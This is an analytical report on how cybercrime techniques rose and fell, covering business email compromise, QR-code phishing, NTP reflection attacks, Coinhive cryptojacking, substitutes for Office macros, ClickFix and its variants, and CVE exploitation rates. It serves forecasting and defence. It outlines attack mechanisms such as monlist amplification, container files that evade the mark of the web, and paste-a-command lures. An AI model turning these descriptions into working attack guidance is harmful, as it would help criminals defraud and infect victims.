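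Microsoft found that 82–84% of opening messages in business email compromise (BEC) in early 2026 were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 9–10% asked directly for a payment or document. If someone answers, the criminal has to keep up the conversation, learn how the company approves payments, and invent a reason for the payment they want. Language models could do some of that work, although victims mentioned AI in only 135 of the BEC complaints made in 2025.

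Gangs also need somewhere to send the money they steal, so they use money mules, who receive it in their own accounts and pass it on. Some mules are victims of romance or employment scams and don't know the money is stolen. Banks can freeze these accounts, so a gang has to keep finding new ones, a problem ransomware gangs avoided by taking payment in Bitcoin.

Two American cases from 2025 show how exposed the receiving accounts are. In March, an elderly house buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million after an email that seemed to come from the title company, which handles the closing of a property sale. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier case and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the transfer.

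### Defences and recalls

The simplest defence is to call the supplier or executive before paying, using a number already on file rather than one in the email. Companies also began to require a second employee's approval for changed bank details, and to flag messages from addresses that closely resembled their own. Some banks held international transfers longer to check them. These controls work even against a perfectly written email, because they don't depend on an employee noticing anything wrong with it.

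In 2018 the FBI set up a Recovery Asset Team to ask banks to freeze stolen funds before money mules could move them. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, home buyers had wired over $449,000 to an impostor, and the full sum was still in the account when the freeze request arrived.

That success rate doesn't apply to BEC as a whole. The incidents also include technical-support scams and account takeovers. Even if all 3,900 had been BEC, they would equal only 16% of the year's BEC complaints. The team can act only when a victim reports quickly and knows where the money went.

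Arrests recovered much less money. BBB describes an international operation in September 2019 that led to 281 arrests and the seizure of nearly $3.7 million, about 0.2% of the losses reported that year. Complaints stopped growing at around the same time. The arrests, better payment controls, or a shortage of businesses that criminals had not already tried could each explain this equally well.

### Quarterly volumes in 2025 and 2026

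Microsoft detected about 10.7 million attempted BEC attacks in the first quarter of 2026, more than 400 times the number of BEC complaints the FBI received in all of 2025. The gap is partly because filters stop many of these messages and many victims never report, but also because sending an opening email is much easier than completing a fraud. In the same quarter Microsoft detected 8.3 billion email phishing threats, nearly 800 for every BEC attack.

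The monthly totals rose 24% in January, fell 8% in February and rose 26% in March, leaving March 44% higher than December. Microsoft's chart shows a higher total for November than for December, so part of the increase was a recovery.

A single gang can produce a larger swing. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes figures from the email-security company Fortra. The APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) reports that wire-transfer BEC rose 136% in one quarter. Fortra attributed the rise to Scripted Sparrow, a group that sends fake invoices for executive coaching. It estimated that the group sends up to 6 million emails a month. That is more than Microsoft's monthly count for all BEC, so the two companies are clearly measuring different things.

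Wire transfers were only 17% of the BEC attacks in Fortra's data, while gift cards were 59%. If there were 100 attacks in the fourth quarter, 17 involved wire transfers, up from about 7 in the previous quarter. The 136% increase is therefore about 10 attacks in every 100, and perhaps nearly all of those 10 came from one gang that had been active since at least June 2024.

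## Phishing with QR codes

Phishing with QR codes took off within one year, 2023, whereas business email compromise took years to spread. It then levelled off at about an eighth of phishing emails in the only data series that gives QR-code phishing's share over time.

### Why the codes worked

A QR code is a square barcode that a phone's camera can read as a web address. Email filters normally check the links in a message against lists of known phishing sites, but a QR code hides the link inside an image. According to Microsoft, whose Defender for Office 365 product filters business email, most filters in 2023 did not analyse the content of every image. Many QR code phishing emails also had little or no text, which left the filters with little else to check.

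Scanning the code also moved the victim from a company computer to a phone. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, points out that an employer's security tools have much less control over a personal phone. It cites a survey in which 97% of respondents used personal devices to reach work accounts.

QR code phishing also depended on people being willing to scan the codes. According to Talos, QR codes had nearly fallen out of use until the pandemic made them a routine way to read restaurant menus without touching a shared copy. But phishers didn't adopt them in large numbers until about three years later, so the habit of scanning was probably a precondition rather than the trigger.

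The most common pretext made using a phone seem natural. The security company ReliaQuest examined a sample of its customers' incidents and found that 56% of the emails asked the reader to reset or turn on Microsoft's two-factor authentication, a second login check that often uses a phone. Another 18% led to fake online banking pages.

### The rise in 2023

The best figures on the rise come from the email-security company Egress, which found QR codes in 0.8% of phishing attacks in 2021–22, 12.4% in 2023 and 12% between January and August 2024, according to PropertyCasualty360. Egress also described this as a 1,400% increase, which obscures that the share stopped rising after 2023.

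From the first period to the second, the log-odds rose from −4.82 to −1.96. The midpoints of the two periods are 18 months apart, so k is about 1.9 per year, and the 10–90 time is about 28 months if the ceiling is 100%. That looks slower than the spread of the leak threat in ransomware, but averaging over long periods obscures the speed of a rise that may have taken only a few months.

The monthly share can also peak well above the annual figure. If QR codes had stayed at 0.8% of phishing until the end of August 2023 and total phishing was the same every month, they would have had to average about 36% from September to December to bring the year's share to 12.4%. A Microsoft data sheet put them at "nearly 20%" of phishing emails around that time, but it links to a news article about a figure of 22%, so the number may not come from Microsoft's own data. One-eighth is therefore a plausible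 estimate of where the technique's share settled, but the share was probably higher for a few months.

Other reports from autumn 2023 also show a rise in QR code phishing, but they measure it differently. Security Magazine's *New report shows 51% rise in QR code phishing for September* gives ReliaQuest's result, a 51% increase in September over the total for January to August. If customers had 100 incidents in those eight months, or 12.5 a month, they had 151 in September, about 12 times the monthly average. A reader who saw only the headline would think that incidents had risen by half. The wording could also mean that September added 51 incidents to the total of 100, which would be about four times the monthly average.

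Talos's evidence is a single QR phishing campaign in the fourth quarter of 2023. It was the first its incident responders had dealt with, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. Microsoft quotes a growth rate of 270% per month for "some attacks", citing a news article from August 2023. At that rate, attacks would multiply almost 700-fold in five months, so the figure can only describe a brief burst or growth from a very small number.

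ReliaQuest's percentage compares one month with eight, and the 270% compares each month with the one before. Neither measures QR codes' share of all phishing, so neither can be used to check Egress's 12.4%.

### Microsoft's image-reading filter

Microsoft's researchers noticed the increase in phishing emails with QR codes in September 2023. More of these emails reached customers for several months, and the company moved engineers from other work to deal with them. Its new filter finds a QR code in an incoming message, extracts the address and checks it like an ordinary link. It can also open the page in an isolated environment before the message reaches the inbox. Microsoft quickly wrote additional rules to detect other signs of a campaign, such as a suspicious sender.

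According to the data sheet, the number of QR phishing emails that Microsoft intercepted fell 94%, from 3 million a day in December 2023 to 179,000 a day in March 2024. Microsoft elsewhere rounds the lower figure to 200,000 and calls it the number of daily "attempts", which would mean that criminals had nearly given up the technique.

The same sheet gives reason for doubt, because it also lists about 179,000 emails a day blocked "by image detection" and about 1.5 million blocked by the rules. The March figure therefore seems to cover only image detection. If the December figure covered both methods, the number fell from 3 million to about 1.7 million, or by 44%. If both figures cover only image detection, the rules may have begun to stop messages that image detection would otherwise have counted. Another line in the sheet gives a total of more than 18 million unique emails a week, or 2.6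 million a day, which would mean hardly any decline.

Egress's figures leave it unclear whether attempts really fell by 94%. The share of phishing that used QR codes was almost the same in January to August 2024 as in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with such a large fall. But if the 2023 average includes a peak of 20% or 36% at the end of the year, then 12% was itself a considerable fall. Egress's customers may also have received a different mix of phishing from Microsoft's.

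Attempts probably declined somewhat, because if they had stayed constant, better detection should have increased the number of blocked emails. The 94% figure is much weaker evidence, particularly since Microsoft uses it to promote the filter.

Phishers also adapted. Microsoft saw them change the codes' colours and build codes out of table cells instead of images. Later, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Darktrace Issues Annual Threat Report* (2026), the security company Darktrace found codes split into two images. The biggest change was moving more codes into attachments. In ReliaQuest's 2023 sample, 12% of incidents involved a code hidden in an attached PDF or JPEG file. By January 2026, PDF and Word attachments carried 96% of the QR attacks that Microsoft detected.

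### The second wave

Counts from 2025 show no clear trend. Darktrace saw 28% more QR phishing in 2025 than in 2024. The email-security company Mimecast, whose data the APWG publishes, counts unique malicious QR codes in attachments. It found more than 1.7 million in the six months to March 2025 and 635,672 in the following quarter. The number rose 13% to 716,306 in the third quarter (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*) and fell 9% to 655,673 in the fourth.

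A count of unique codes is a poor guide to the number of emails, because a phisher can send the same code to one person or to a million. In the third quarter, Mimecast attributed 1.15 million attacks to one web domain, more than the number of unique codes it found from all sources. The APWG reports that attacks through that domain fell 64% in the fourth quarter, while the number of unique codes fell only 9%.

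Microsoft's count then rose from 7.6 million QR attacks in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March. This is consistent with the 9% fall, which covers the previous quarter. Microsoft also saw a decline in late 2025, followed by a 35% drop in January, which implies a December total of about 11.7 million. March's count was therefore 146% above January's but only 60% above December's.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the second quarter shows how quickly the wave receded. Dividing its counts, and those for the first quarter, by all the email phishing that Microsoft detected gives the share:

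| Month in 2026 | QR phishing | All email phishing | QR share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7.6 million | 2.9 billion | 0.26% |
| March | 18.7 million | 2.6 billion | 0.72% |
| April | 17.4 million | 2.7 billion | 0.64% |
| June | 8.3 million | 2.4 billion | 0.35% |

The second wave was much smaller than the first, even at its peak. The March total works out to about 600,000 a day, a fifth of the figure Microsoft gave for December 2023.

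The shares are also far below Egress's 12%, and the passage of time may not be the main reason. Three million emails a day is 93 million a month. If Microsoft's total in December 2023 was similar to its totals in 2026, QR codes made up only 3–4% of phishing at the peak and never reached the 5% threshold for takeoff. For 93 million to be 20% of the total, Microsoft would have had to detect about 465 million phishing emails that month, a sixth of its recent level. The billions of emails Microsoft counts may include many crude ones that any filter would stop. If Egress mostly examines messages that have already passed another filter, a technique designed to evade filters will make up a larger share of them.

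QR codes look dominant when they are measured within a narrow category such as malicious PDFs. According to MSP Channel's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report*, the security company Barracuda found QR codes in 70% of malicious PDFs in January 2026, but they appeared in about 0.3% of the phishing emails Microsoft detected that month. Barracuda's figure, the share of malicious PDFs that contained QR codes, is also easy to confuse with Microsoft's finding that 65% of QR code attacks that month used a PDF.

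The share of QR attacks that used PDFs fell from 79% in April to 58% in June, as phishers moved back towards Word files. Codes placed directly in the body of an email rose 336% in March, to 5% of QR attacks, then almost disappeared.

Microsoft links the decline in QR phishing to its action against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out ready-made phishing pages. In early March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several companies disrupted the service's infrastructure. Tycoon2FA's pages were used in 20% of QR campaigns in March and 14% in June. If those percentages also hold for individual emails, the number of QR phishing emails leading to its pages fell from about 3.7 million to 1.2 million, which explains only a quarter of the total decline. QR phishing that led to other sites fell by about half. The disruption may have discouraged other phishers, but that effect can't be separated from the end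 of a few large campaigns using Microsoft's figures.

Phishing overall did not show the same decline. The APWG counted 10.1% more phishing attacks in the second quarter than in the first, and its total for June was the highest since April 2023. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter reports that QR phishing declined further and remained far below its peak earlier in the year, while email phishing overall rose sharply. Microsoft detected nearly 3 billion phishing emails in September, 41% more than in August.

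Some phishers still rely on QR codes. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* describes a campaign, still active in late June, that automatically generates a PDF with a QR code for each victim. When a victim scans the code and enters a password on the fake Microsoft page, the attacker uses the stolen mailbox to send the lure to the victim's contacts. In August, another campaign sent legal organisations personalised salary reviews with QR codes.

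### What extrapolation would have predicted

A forecaster in October 2023 who believed that QR codes made up 1% of phishing from January to August could have put September's share at 12%, because ReliaQuest's figures suggest a twelvefold rise. The log-odds would then have risen from −4.60 to −1.99 in the four and a half months between the midpoints of the two periods. If the log-odds kept rising at that rate, with a ceiling of 100% on the share, QR codes would pass 50% of phishing around the end of December.

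A more cautious forecaster could have waited for Egress's figure for all of 2023. The slope of 1.9 per year implies dominance by July 2024 and an average share of about 41% for January to August 2024, but Egress measured 12% for that period.

The same method would have failed again in 2026. The log-odds of Microsoft's share rose by 1.01 between January and March, or 0.51 per month. At that rate, QR codes would have become dominant around the start of 2027, but by June the monthly count had fallen 56%.

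In each case the forecaster has measured the speed of growth reasonably well but assumed the wrong ceiling. The growth rate gave almost no information about where growth would stop, but the way the technique worked gave some clues. QR codes were useful to attackers mainly because email filters didn't read them, and filter vendors could fix that without any help from victims. Microsoft, which calls itself the largest email-security provider, could make these attacks less likely to succeed across a large part of the market with one update, and it needed only a few months. A software update can't get stolen data back from a gang, so the threat to leak that data didn't have the same weakness.

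Phishers also had no need to switch entirely to QR codes. Victims need a phone to scan a code but can simply click an ordinary link, and 78% of the email threats Microsoft detected in early 2026 still relied on links. Phishers can return to links once filters can read the codes, as they have done with other techniques after defences improved, and use codes again when they find a file format that the filters read badly.

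## Four techniques that rose or collapsed within months

Some techniques have risen or collapsed even faster than QR phishing. Denial-of-service attacks that bounce traffic off internet time servers grew from almost nothing to a sixth of all denial-of-service attacks in three months. Hidden cryptocurrency mining in web browsers reached tens of thousands of sites two months after a ready-made tool appeared, and largely disappeared after that tool shut down. Malicious Office macros, long a standard way to deliver malware by email, became rare in about a year and a half. ClickFix, which tricks victims into infecting their own computers, went from first sightings to widespread use in roughly a year. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample.

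### Attacks reflected off time servers, 2013–14

Computers set their clocks by querying Network Time Protocol (NTP) servers. In 2013, many of these servers also answered a diagnostic command, monlist, with a list of the last 600 computers that had contacted them. An attacker could send this short command with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the server would send its much longer reply to the victim.

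The weakness was public knowledge. *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla* (Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2014) recounts that a survey of such weaknesses had predicted NTP would become one of the most potent. To exploit it, attackers needed a list of servers that still answered monlist, which they could compile by sending a packet to every address on the internet. The researchers saw these scans in a darknet, a large block of unused addresses that receives little legitimate traffic. Large-scale scanning began in mid-December 2013, and attack traffic on the network that operates the darknet rose about a week later. The data don't explain why the scanning began that month.

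Arbor Networks, which sells traffic analysis and protection against such attacks, supplied figures from more than 300 networks. It estimated that these networks carried between a third and a half of all internet traffic. NTP's share of that traffic rose a thousandfold, from about 0.001% at the start of November 2013 to a peak of about 1%, or roughly 700 gigabits per second (Gbps), on 11 February 2014. By the start of May, it had fallen to about 0.1%.

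Traffic volume gives most weight to the largest attacks. Arbor also classified its customers' attacks, about 300,000 a month, by type and size. Czyz and colleagues report NTP's share of each size class, along with weekly counts of servers that still answered monlist:

| Month | Under 2 Gbps | 2–20 Gbps | Over 20 Gbps | All attacks | Vulnerable servers, mid-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07% | |
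| December 2013 | 1% | 6% | 22% | 1% | |
| January 2014 | 2% | 12% | 18% | 3% | 1,277,000 |
| February 2014 | 12% | 51% | 63% | 17% | 235,000 |
| March 2014 | 13% | 64% | 70% | 18% | 122,000 |
| April 2014 | 6% | 44% | 41% | 10% | 106,000 |

NTP's share of all attacks passed the 5% takeoff threshold between January and February. Its log-odds rose from −7.26 in November to −1.59 in February. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate k was about 1.9 per month and the 10–90 time was about 2.3 months. With a ceiling of 20%, which is closer to where the share levelled off, the 10–90 time was 1.8 months. The log-odds rose by about 2.7, 1.1 and 1.9 in successive months, so the jump in February was in line with the earlier growth.

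The technique became dominant among attacks above 2 Gbps but never came close among all attacks, because about 90% of attacks were small and few of those used NTP. Arbor probably missed some small attacks, so NTP's true overall share was probably even lower. Prolexic, another protection company, found NTP in 17% of attacks in the first quarter of 2014, while Arbor's monthly figures averaged 13%. A third company reported that NTP accounted for most attacks in January, when Arbor's figure was 3%.

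The number of vulnerable servers fell from 1.4 million on 10 January to 677,000 two weeks later, and levelled off at around 110,000 in late March. North American operators repaired or shut off 97% of theirs, and South American operators 63%. Volunteers and national computer-emergency teams had contacted operators directly, and the attacks were clogging the operators' networks. Czyz and colleagues think both could explain the decline but could not establish which mattered. A year of similar publicity had barely reduced the number of open DNS resolvers, which attackers can abuse in the same way. Many of those resolvers are in customers' home equipment, which is harder to update than a professionally managed server.

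The repairs did not reduce attacks right away. Between mid-January and mid-March the number of vulnerable servers fell by 90%, but NTP's share of attacks rose from 3% to 18% and the number of victims visible each week nearly tripled. Attackers used the remaining servers more heavily, and each sent roughly ten times as many packets as before. A few faulty servers answered a single packet with gigabytes of data. When NTP's share finally fell in April, the number of vulnerable servers had barely changed for weeks, so some of the decline may have come from operators filtering NTP traffic.

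Colorado State University secured its servers on 24 January, and its NTP traffic returned to its earlier level. But local repairs were not enough, because other organisations on the same regional network were slower to secure theirs, and attackers used those servers throughout February.

Attackers kept using the technique after the surge ended. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) tested "booters", services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, and found that most of the reliable attacks they delivered still used NTP. Nearly all the packets matched the sizes of monlist replies. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) found that DNS, NTP and CLDAP, a directory protocol, still accounted for 89.9% of attacks of this kind observed at an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Police action against booters was not obviously more effective than the repairs. Hiesgen and colleagues compared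 the dates of two police operations with trends in reflected attacks and could not identify a clear effect.

### Mining in visitors' browsers, 2017–19

Mining a cryptocurrency means performing long calculations in return for new coins. A script on a web page can make visitors' computers do this work while whoever placed the script collects the coins. The mining slows the computers and uses the visitors' electricity.

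A ready-made service called Coinhive triggered the rise of browser-based mining. According to *SoK* (2021), a survey of malicious mining software, Coinhive was the first company to offer a mining script that worked in a browser without further development. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) reports that the script first appeared in September 2017 on a German image board, which tested it as a way for users to pay. Site owners only had to add the script to their pages. Coinhive ran the servers, paid site owners in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace, and kept 30%.

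Coinhive presented cryptocurrency mining as an alternative to advertising, but its original script could run without asking visitors. Within a couple of months, thousands of people were running it without consent or had planted it on sites they had broken into. The company later introduced a version that required consent, but it attracted much less interest, according to *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018).

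The best evidence of how fast Coinhive spread is a count from PublicWWW, a search engine for the source code of web pages. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues, 2020) reports that PublicWWW listed more than 30,000 sites with Coinhive's script by November 2017, about two months after launch. Such counts can be too low. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* found 836 sites that loaded the script directly from Coinhive and another 940 that connected to its mining servers but didn't load the script from Coinhive, so a search for the script's usual address would have missed more than half of them.

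Even so, few websites ever ran browser miners. A detection program called CMTracker found mining on 2,770 of 853,936 popular web pages, or 0.3%, and on 868 of the 100,000 most visited sites, or 0.9%. Varlioglu and colleagues estimate that mining affected more than 10 million people a month, which is possible because a single popular site can reach many people. None of these figures gives browser mining's share of attacks, so this case has no k to compare with the others.

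Yearly totals also make it hard to tell when the growth happened. The security company Symantec blocked about 16 million mining attacks in 2017 and 69 million in 2018, more than four times as many. But if nearly all the 2017 attacks came in the four months after Coinhive's launch, the monthly average rose 44%, from 4 million in those months to 5.8 million in 2018. Most of the growth would then have occurred before 2018.

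Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019, saying the service was no longer economically viable. The price of Monero had fallen by as much as 85% in a year, and a change to the currency's rules had also hurt profits. A site owner who had been making $70 a month after Coinhive's 30% fee would have made $10.50 from the same number of coins after an 85% fall.

About eight months after the closure, Varlioglu and colleagues ran CMTracker again on the 2,770 sites and found only 24 still mining, or 0.9%. They also checked 500 of the sites by hand:

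| What they found | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mining script | 344 | 68.8% |
| Site no longer online | 92 | 18.4% |
| Coinhive's script, which no longer worked | 58 | 11.6% |
| Another working mining script | 6 | 1.2% |

The manual check supports the program's result. But rechecking a fixed list of sites can show only which ones stopped mining, because the list leaves out any site that started later. To look for new sites, the researchers searched PublicWWW for the eight scripts they had found on the 24 sites. The search found 632 sites, about 2% of the number that had carried Coinhive's script in late 2017, but it could not find sites that used scripts the researchers didn't know about.

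In September 2019, PublicWWW still listed over 7,000 sites with Coinhive's script, nearly a quarter of the 2017 number, even though the script could no longer earn anything. Varlioglu and colleagues infer that the other 23,000 sites removed it after the service stopped. But the earlier count dates from 16 months before the closure, so some sites may have removed the script while Coinhive was still running.

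The fall in the Monero price probably mattered more than Coinhive's closure. Rival scripts existed, and some users had switched to them when companies began to block Coinhive in 2018. If losing Coinhive had been the main problem, many more would have switched in 2019. But mining earned more than advertising only if a visitor stayed for longer than about five and a half minutes, according to earlier research that Varlioglu and colleagues cite. That helps to explain why the surviving miners mostly used free-film sites. Intruders may also have forgotten some of the scripts they planted, like the 58 that were still sending requests to Coinhive's servers after they shut down.

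### The search for a replacement for Office macros, 2021–23

A macro is a small program inside a Word or Excel document. Criminals emailed documents with a pretext for enabling macros, and if the recipient enabled them, the macro installed malware.

Microsoft closed this route in two steps. In October 2021 it announced that it would disable XL4 macros, which work only in Excel, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros, which work across Office, in files from the internet. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), from the email-security company Proofpoint, describes how attackers responded, using campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers had analysed by hand.

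Proofpoint recorded almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many with XL4 macros, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. Combined use of the two fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of this decline came before Microsoft finished introducing the VBA block in July, so some criminals seem to have acted on the announcement without waiting for their attacks to fail.

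Press reports link the same 66% figure to other periods. Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023) gives it as the fall in 2022, while CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) mentions it in connection with data from January 2021 to March 2023. But both report that macros had almost disappeared from Proofpoint's data by 2023, and IBM found a 93% fall in spam emails with macro documents that year, and almost none after late March.

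The decline was uneven because a few large groups carry out much of the activity. XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware became more active. A forecaster looking only at that month would have concluded that the block was failing.

The first substitutes exploited a gap in Microsoft's macro block. Windows attaches a label, the "mark of the web", to files from the internet, and Office used it to decide which macros to block. If a criminal put a document inside a container file, such as an ISO disk image, the container received the label but the document did not. Containers could also hold other malicious files, including Windows shortcuts (LNK files), which can run commands when opened.

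Proofpoint reported that campaigns using container files or shortcuts rose by nearly 175% between October 2021 and June 2022. Those using shortcuts rose 1,675%, but there must have been very few at the start. For example, a rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce that percentage.

These growth rates don't show when the substitutes overtook macros. Suppose 100 campaigns used macros in October 2021 and 20 used substitutes. By June, a 66% fall would leave 34 macro campaigns, and a 175% rise would bring the substitutes to 55. If only 5 campaigns had used substitutes at the start, there would be 14 in June, and macros would still lead by more than two to one.

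No single format took over for long:

| Substitute | Rise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO files | Campaigns up over 150% from October 2021 to June 2022 | Fell after Microsoft changed how Windows labelled their contents in November 2022 |
| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% since October 2021 | Peaked in June and September 2022 |
| HTML smuggling, which hides a malicious file inside a web page attached to an email | Rose sharply from June to October 2022 | Rose again in February 2023 |
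| PDF attachments | Several groups began using them in December 2022 | Spiked in early 2023, and at least one group was still testing new versions in April |
| OneNote files | First campaigns in December 2022, over 120 by spring 2023 | Microsoft began blocking 120 types of embedded file in April 2023 |

OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, had the shortest cycle. Its files could hold scripts, shortcuts or programs that ran when the reader clicked them. Dozens of criminal groups adopted the format within about a month of the first campaigns. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* also dates the sharp rise to early January 2023, after ISO files had begun to decline. In April, a Microsoft update stopped users from opening the most dangerous kinds of embedded file. People who had not installed it remained exposed, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The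 Adventures of Malicious OneNote Attachments in Cortex XDR Land*.

The order of events suggests that Microsoft's fixes helped end the use of ISO and OneNote files. The evidence is weaker for shortcuts and HTML smuggling, because no fix matches the dates of their rise and fall. Criminals may have dropped them because security products learned to detect them or because something newer worked better.

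The group that distributed the Qakbot malware had used macros almost exclusively, but after the macro block it tried as many as six methods in one month. In 2023, before ClickFix appeared, Proofpoint analyst Selena Larson told Dark Reading, "We haven't seen anything that has the same type of durability" as the macro attachment.

### ClickFix since 2024

A web page shows a fake error message or a fake test of whether the visitor is human. It tells the visitor to get past this by pasting a command into a Windows tool and running it, which downloads malware.

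ClickFix needed neither a new software flaw nor a commercial service. Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime, reported in March 2025 that ClickFix, first seen in targeted attacks the year before, had become mainstream. Imitation is the most likely explanation for its spread. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*, which covers the period after the macro block, describes how one group adopts a technique and others use it within weeks or months. ClickFix is easy to copy because anyone who lands on the page can see the lure. The evidence for imitation is indirect, however, because none of these accounts traces the lure from one gang to the next.

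The loss of macros may also have made criminals more willing to try ClickFix. But macro attacks had nearly vanished by early 2023, and gangs had tried several substitutes before ClickFix appeared, so the link is weak.

ClickFix accounted for nearly 8% of all the attacks that the antivirus company ESET blocked in the first half of 2025, second only to phishing. TechRadar's *ClickFix fake error message malware spikes over 500%* gives the increase from the second half of 2024 as 517%. If ESET blocked the same total number of attacks in both periods, ClickFix's share rose from about 1.3% to 8%, which would place its rapid growth in early 2025.

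The log-odds would then have risen by about 1.9 in six months, which gives a k of 0.31 per month and a 10–90 time of 14 months. A forecaster who extended that trend with a ceiling of 100% would have expected ClickFix to pass half of all blocked attacks in late October 2025 and to average almost 80% in the first half of 2026.

Instead, detections fell and then partly recovered. ESET (2026) reports a rise of 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but says that detections remained below the level of the initial boom. If that comparison applies to half-year totals, the path looks like this, with the second half of 2024 set to 100:

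| ESET reporting period | Detections | Share, if total attacks were constant |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 100 | 1.3% |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 617 | 8% |
| June to November 2025 | Under 297 | Under 4% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Under 617 | Under 8% |

The 108% increase therefore followed a fall of more than half, and anyone who read only the latest report would think ClickFix was spreading faster than ever. On these assumptions, its share dropped back below the 5% threshold in late 2025. The true figures are probably higher, because ESET counts only the attacks it detects at the fake page and records many that it blocks at later stages under other names.

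Microsoft's data suggest a much larger role. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) puts ClickFix at 47% of attacks in Microsoft's notifications to customers. The article appeared in September 2026, but the figure comes from the *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025. The 47% therefore includes the initial boom but no attacks after June 2025.

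The two percentages can both be right because they have different denominators. ESET counts every attack its software blocked, however crude, while Microsoft counts only attacks that led to a notification. Suppose 80 of 1,000 attempted attacks use ClickFix. If automatic defences stop half of the ClickFix attacks and 95% of the others, 40 ClickFix attacks and 46 others get through. ClickFix then makes up 8% of attempts but 47% of the attacks that reach an analyst. This example shows only that such a gap is possible, since neither company has published its rate of missed attacks.

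Proofpoint's *Human Factor Report* also reported rapid early growth, with malware campaigns that used links to ClickFix pages rising by nearly 400% in a year. As with the shortcut files, the percentage doesn't show how common these campaigns were at the start.

ClickFix was still in regular use in 2026. In the summary of its next annual report, Microsoft (2026) lists it among the techniques criminals still use to exploit people for initial access, but gives no share to compare with the 47%. That report covers July 2025 to June 2026, the period when ESET's detections fell and recovered. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, found that ransomware groups still relied on ClickFix-style lures in the first half of 2026.

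Criminals have also changed the lure several times. In a version called CrashFix, a fake ad blocker waits an hour after installation, crashes the browser, and then offers a repair that infects the computer. In ConsentFix, which uses no malware, the victim pastes a web address into a fake verification page, and a code in that address gives the attacker access to the victim's Microsoft account, often without a password or second login check.

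Another version, which ESET calls AI-fix, puts the instructions on pages that Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft host for users of their AI tools. Readers may trust the advice because it appears to come from a chatbot. The attack itself is unchanged, and a person can write the instructions, so a count of AI-fix pages would not measure how many attacks are AI-written.

### How much warning the triggers gave

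Microsoft's decision on macros gave the clearest advance notice. Forecasters knew which technique would decline and roughly when, but they could not tell what would replace it. Proofpoint's researchers first thought criminals might turn to XLL files, an add-in format for Excel. Use of XLL files rose slightly but stayed far below use of containers and shortcuts.

Knowing about the time servers' weakness was not enough to predict when attackers would exploit it. Scanning rose about a week before attacks did, but the signal was hard to interpret because roughly half of the increase came from researchers counting vulnerable servers. Scanning also stayed heavy after operators had fixed most of the servers, so an alarm based on scans would have kept sounding while attacks declined.

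Coinhive was easier to follow because it launched openly and anyone could search for sites that used its script. Its fall was also partly predictable, because everyone involved was paid in a currency with a public price. A forecaster who tracked only the number of sites would have missed the fall, since abandoned scripts stayed in place after they stopped earning money.

Forecasters had no outside event to watch for before ClickFix spread. In 2024 it would have looked like a new lure that a few groups were trying, much as OneNote files had in December 2022. Both spread quickly, but Microsoft could restrict what OneNote files were able to open. ClickFix relies on tools that people also use for legitimate work, and criminals can change the story on the page whenever victims learn to recognise it.

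Even when a company can block a technique by updating its own software, the effect may not last. Microsoft's image-reading filter appeared to suppress QR phishing in early 2024, but ESET found QR codes in about 11% of the phishing emails it detected in the first half of 2026, close to the 12% that Egress measured two years earlier.

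## Techniques that spread slowly or never spread

All the techniques covered so far spread widely enough for someone to measure them. Data on them can show how fast a technique grows once it takes off, but not how often new techniques take off, because that calculation also needs the ones that didn't. Suppose 10 new criminal techniques take off. A researcher who studies only those 10 can measure their growth accurately, but can't tell whether criminals tried 20 techniques, which would make the chance of takeoff 50%, or 200, which would make it 5%.

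Examples of techniques that failed to spread are hard to find, because security companies tend to name a technique only after they have seen it several times, and criminals who try something and give up have no reason to publish the result. Some failures are also temporary, and a list of them compiled in 2010 would have included ransomware.

### The share of software flaws that attackers exploit

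The public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue lists disclosed software security flaws, or vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone ever attacks them. Researchers can therefore count how many of them attackers later use.

Between July 2016 and December 2022, four organisations with sensors around the world recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 security flaws published by the end of that period, or 6.4%. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) used these organisations' data to train the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each listed flaw in the next 30 days.

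The true share could be higher or lower. A flaw that attackers used only before July 2016 counts as unexploited, as does one published in December 2022 and attacked the following spring. The sensors mostly detect attacks that already have a signature, and they can't distinguish criminals from researchers testing a flaw. Jacobs and colleagues believe that such researchers cause little of the activity, though the team has no reliable estimate.

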